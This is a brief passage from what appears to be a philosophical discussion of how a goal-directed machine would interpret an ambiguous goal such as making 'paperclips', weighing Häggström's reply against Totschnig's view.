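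Häggström's reply works when the machine's present goal gives a definite answer, as it does when the alternative is to preserve ecosystems. It doesn't help the machine choose between two readings of "paperclip", where the machine might consider which reading there is better reason to adopt. A machine that cared about such reasons could be guided by its view of what makes a goal worth having, as Totschnig expects, but one that didn't would have to choose in some other way.
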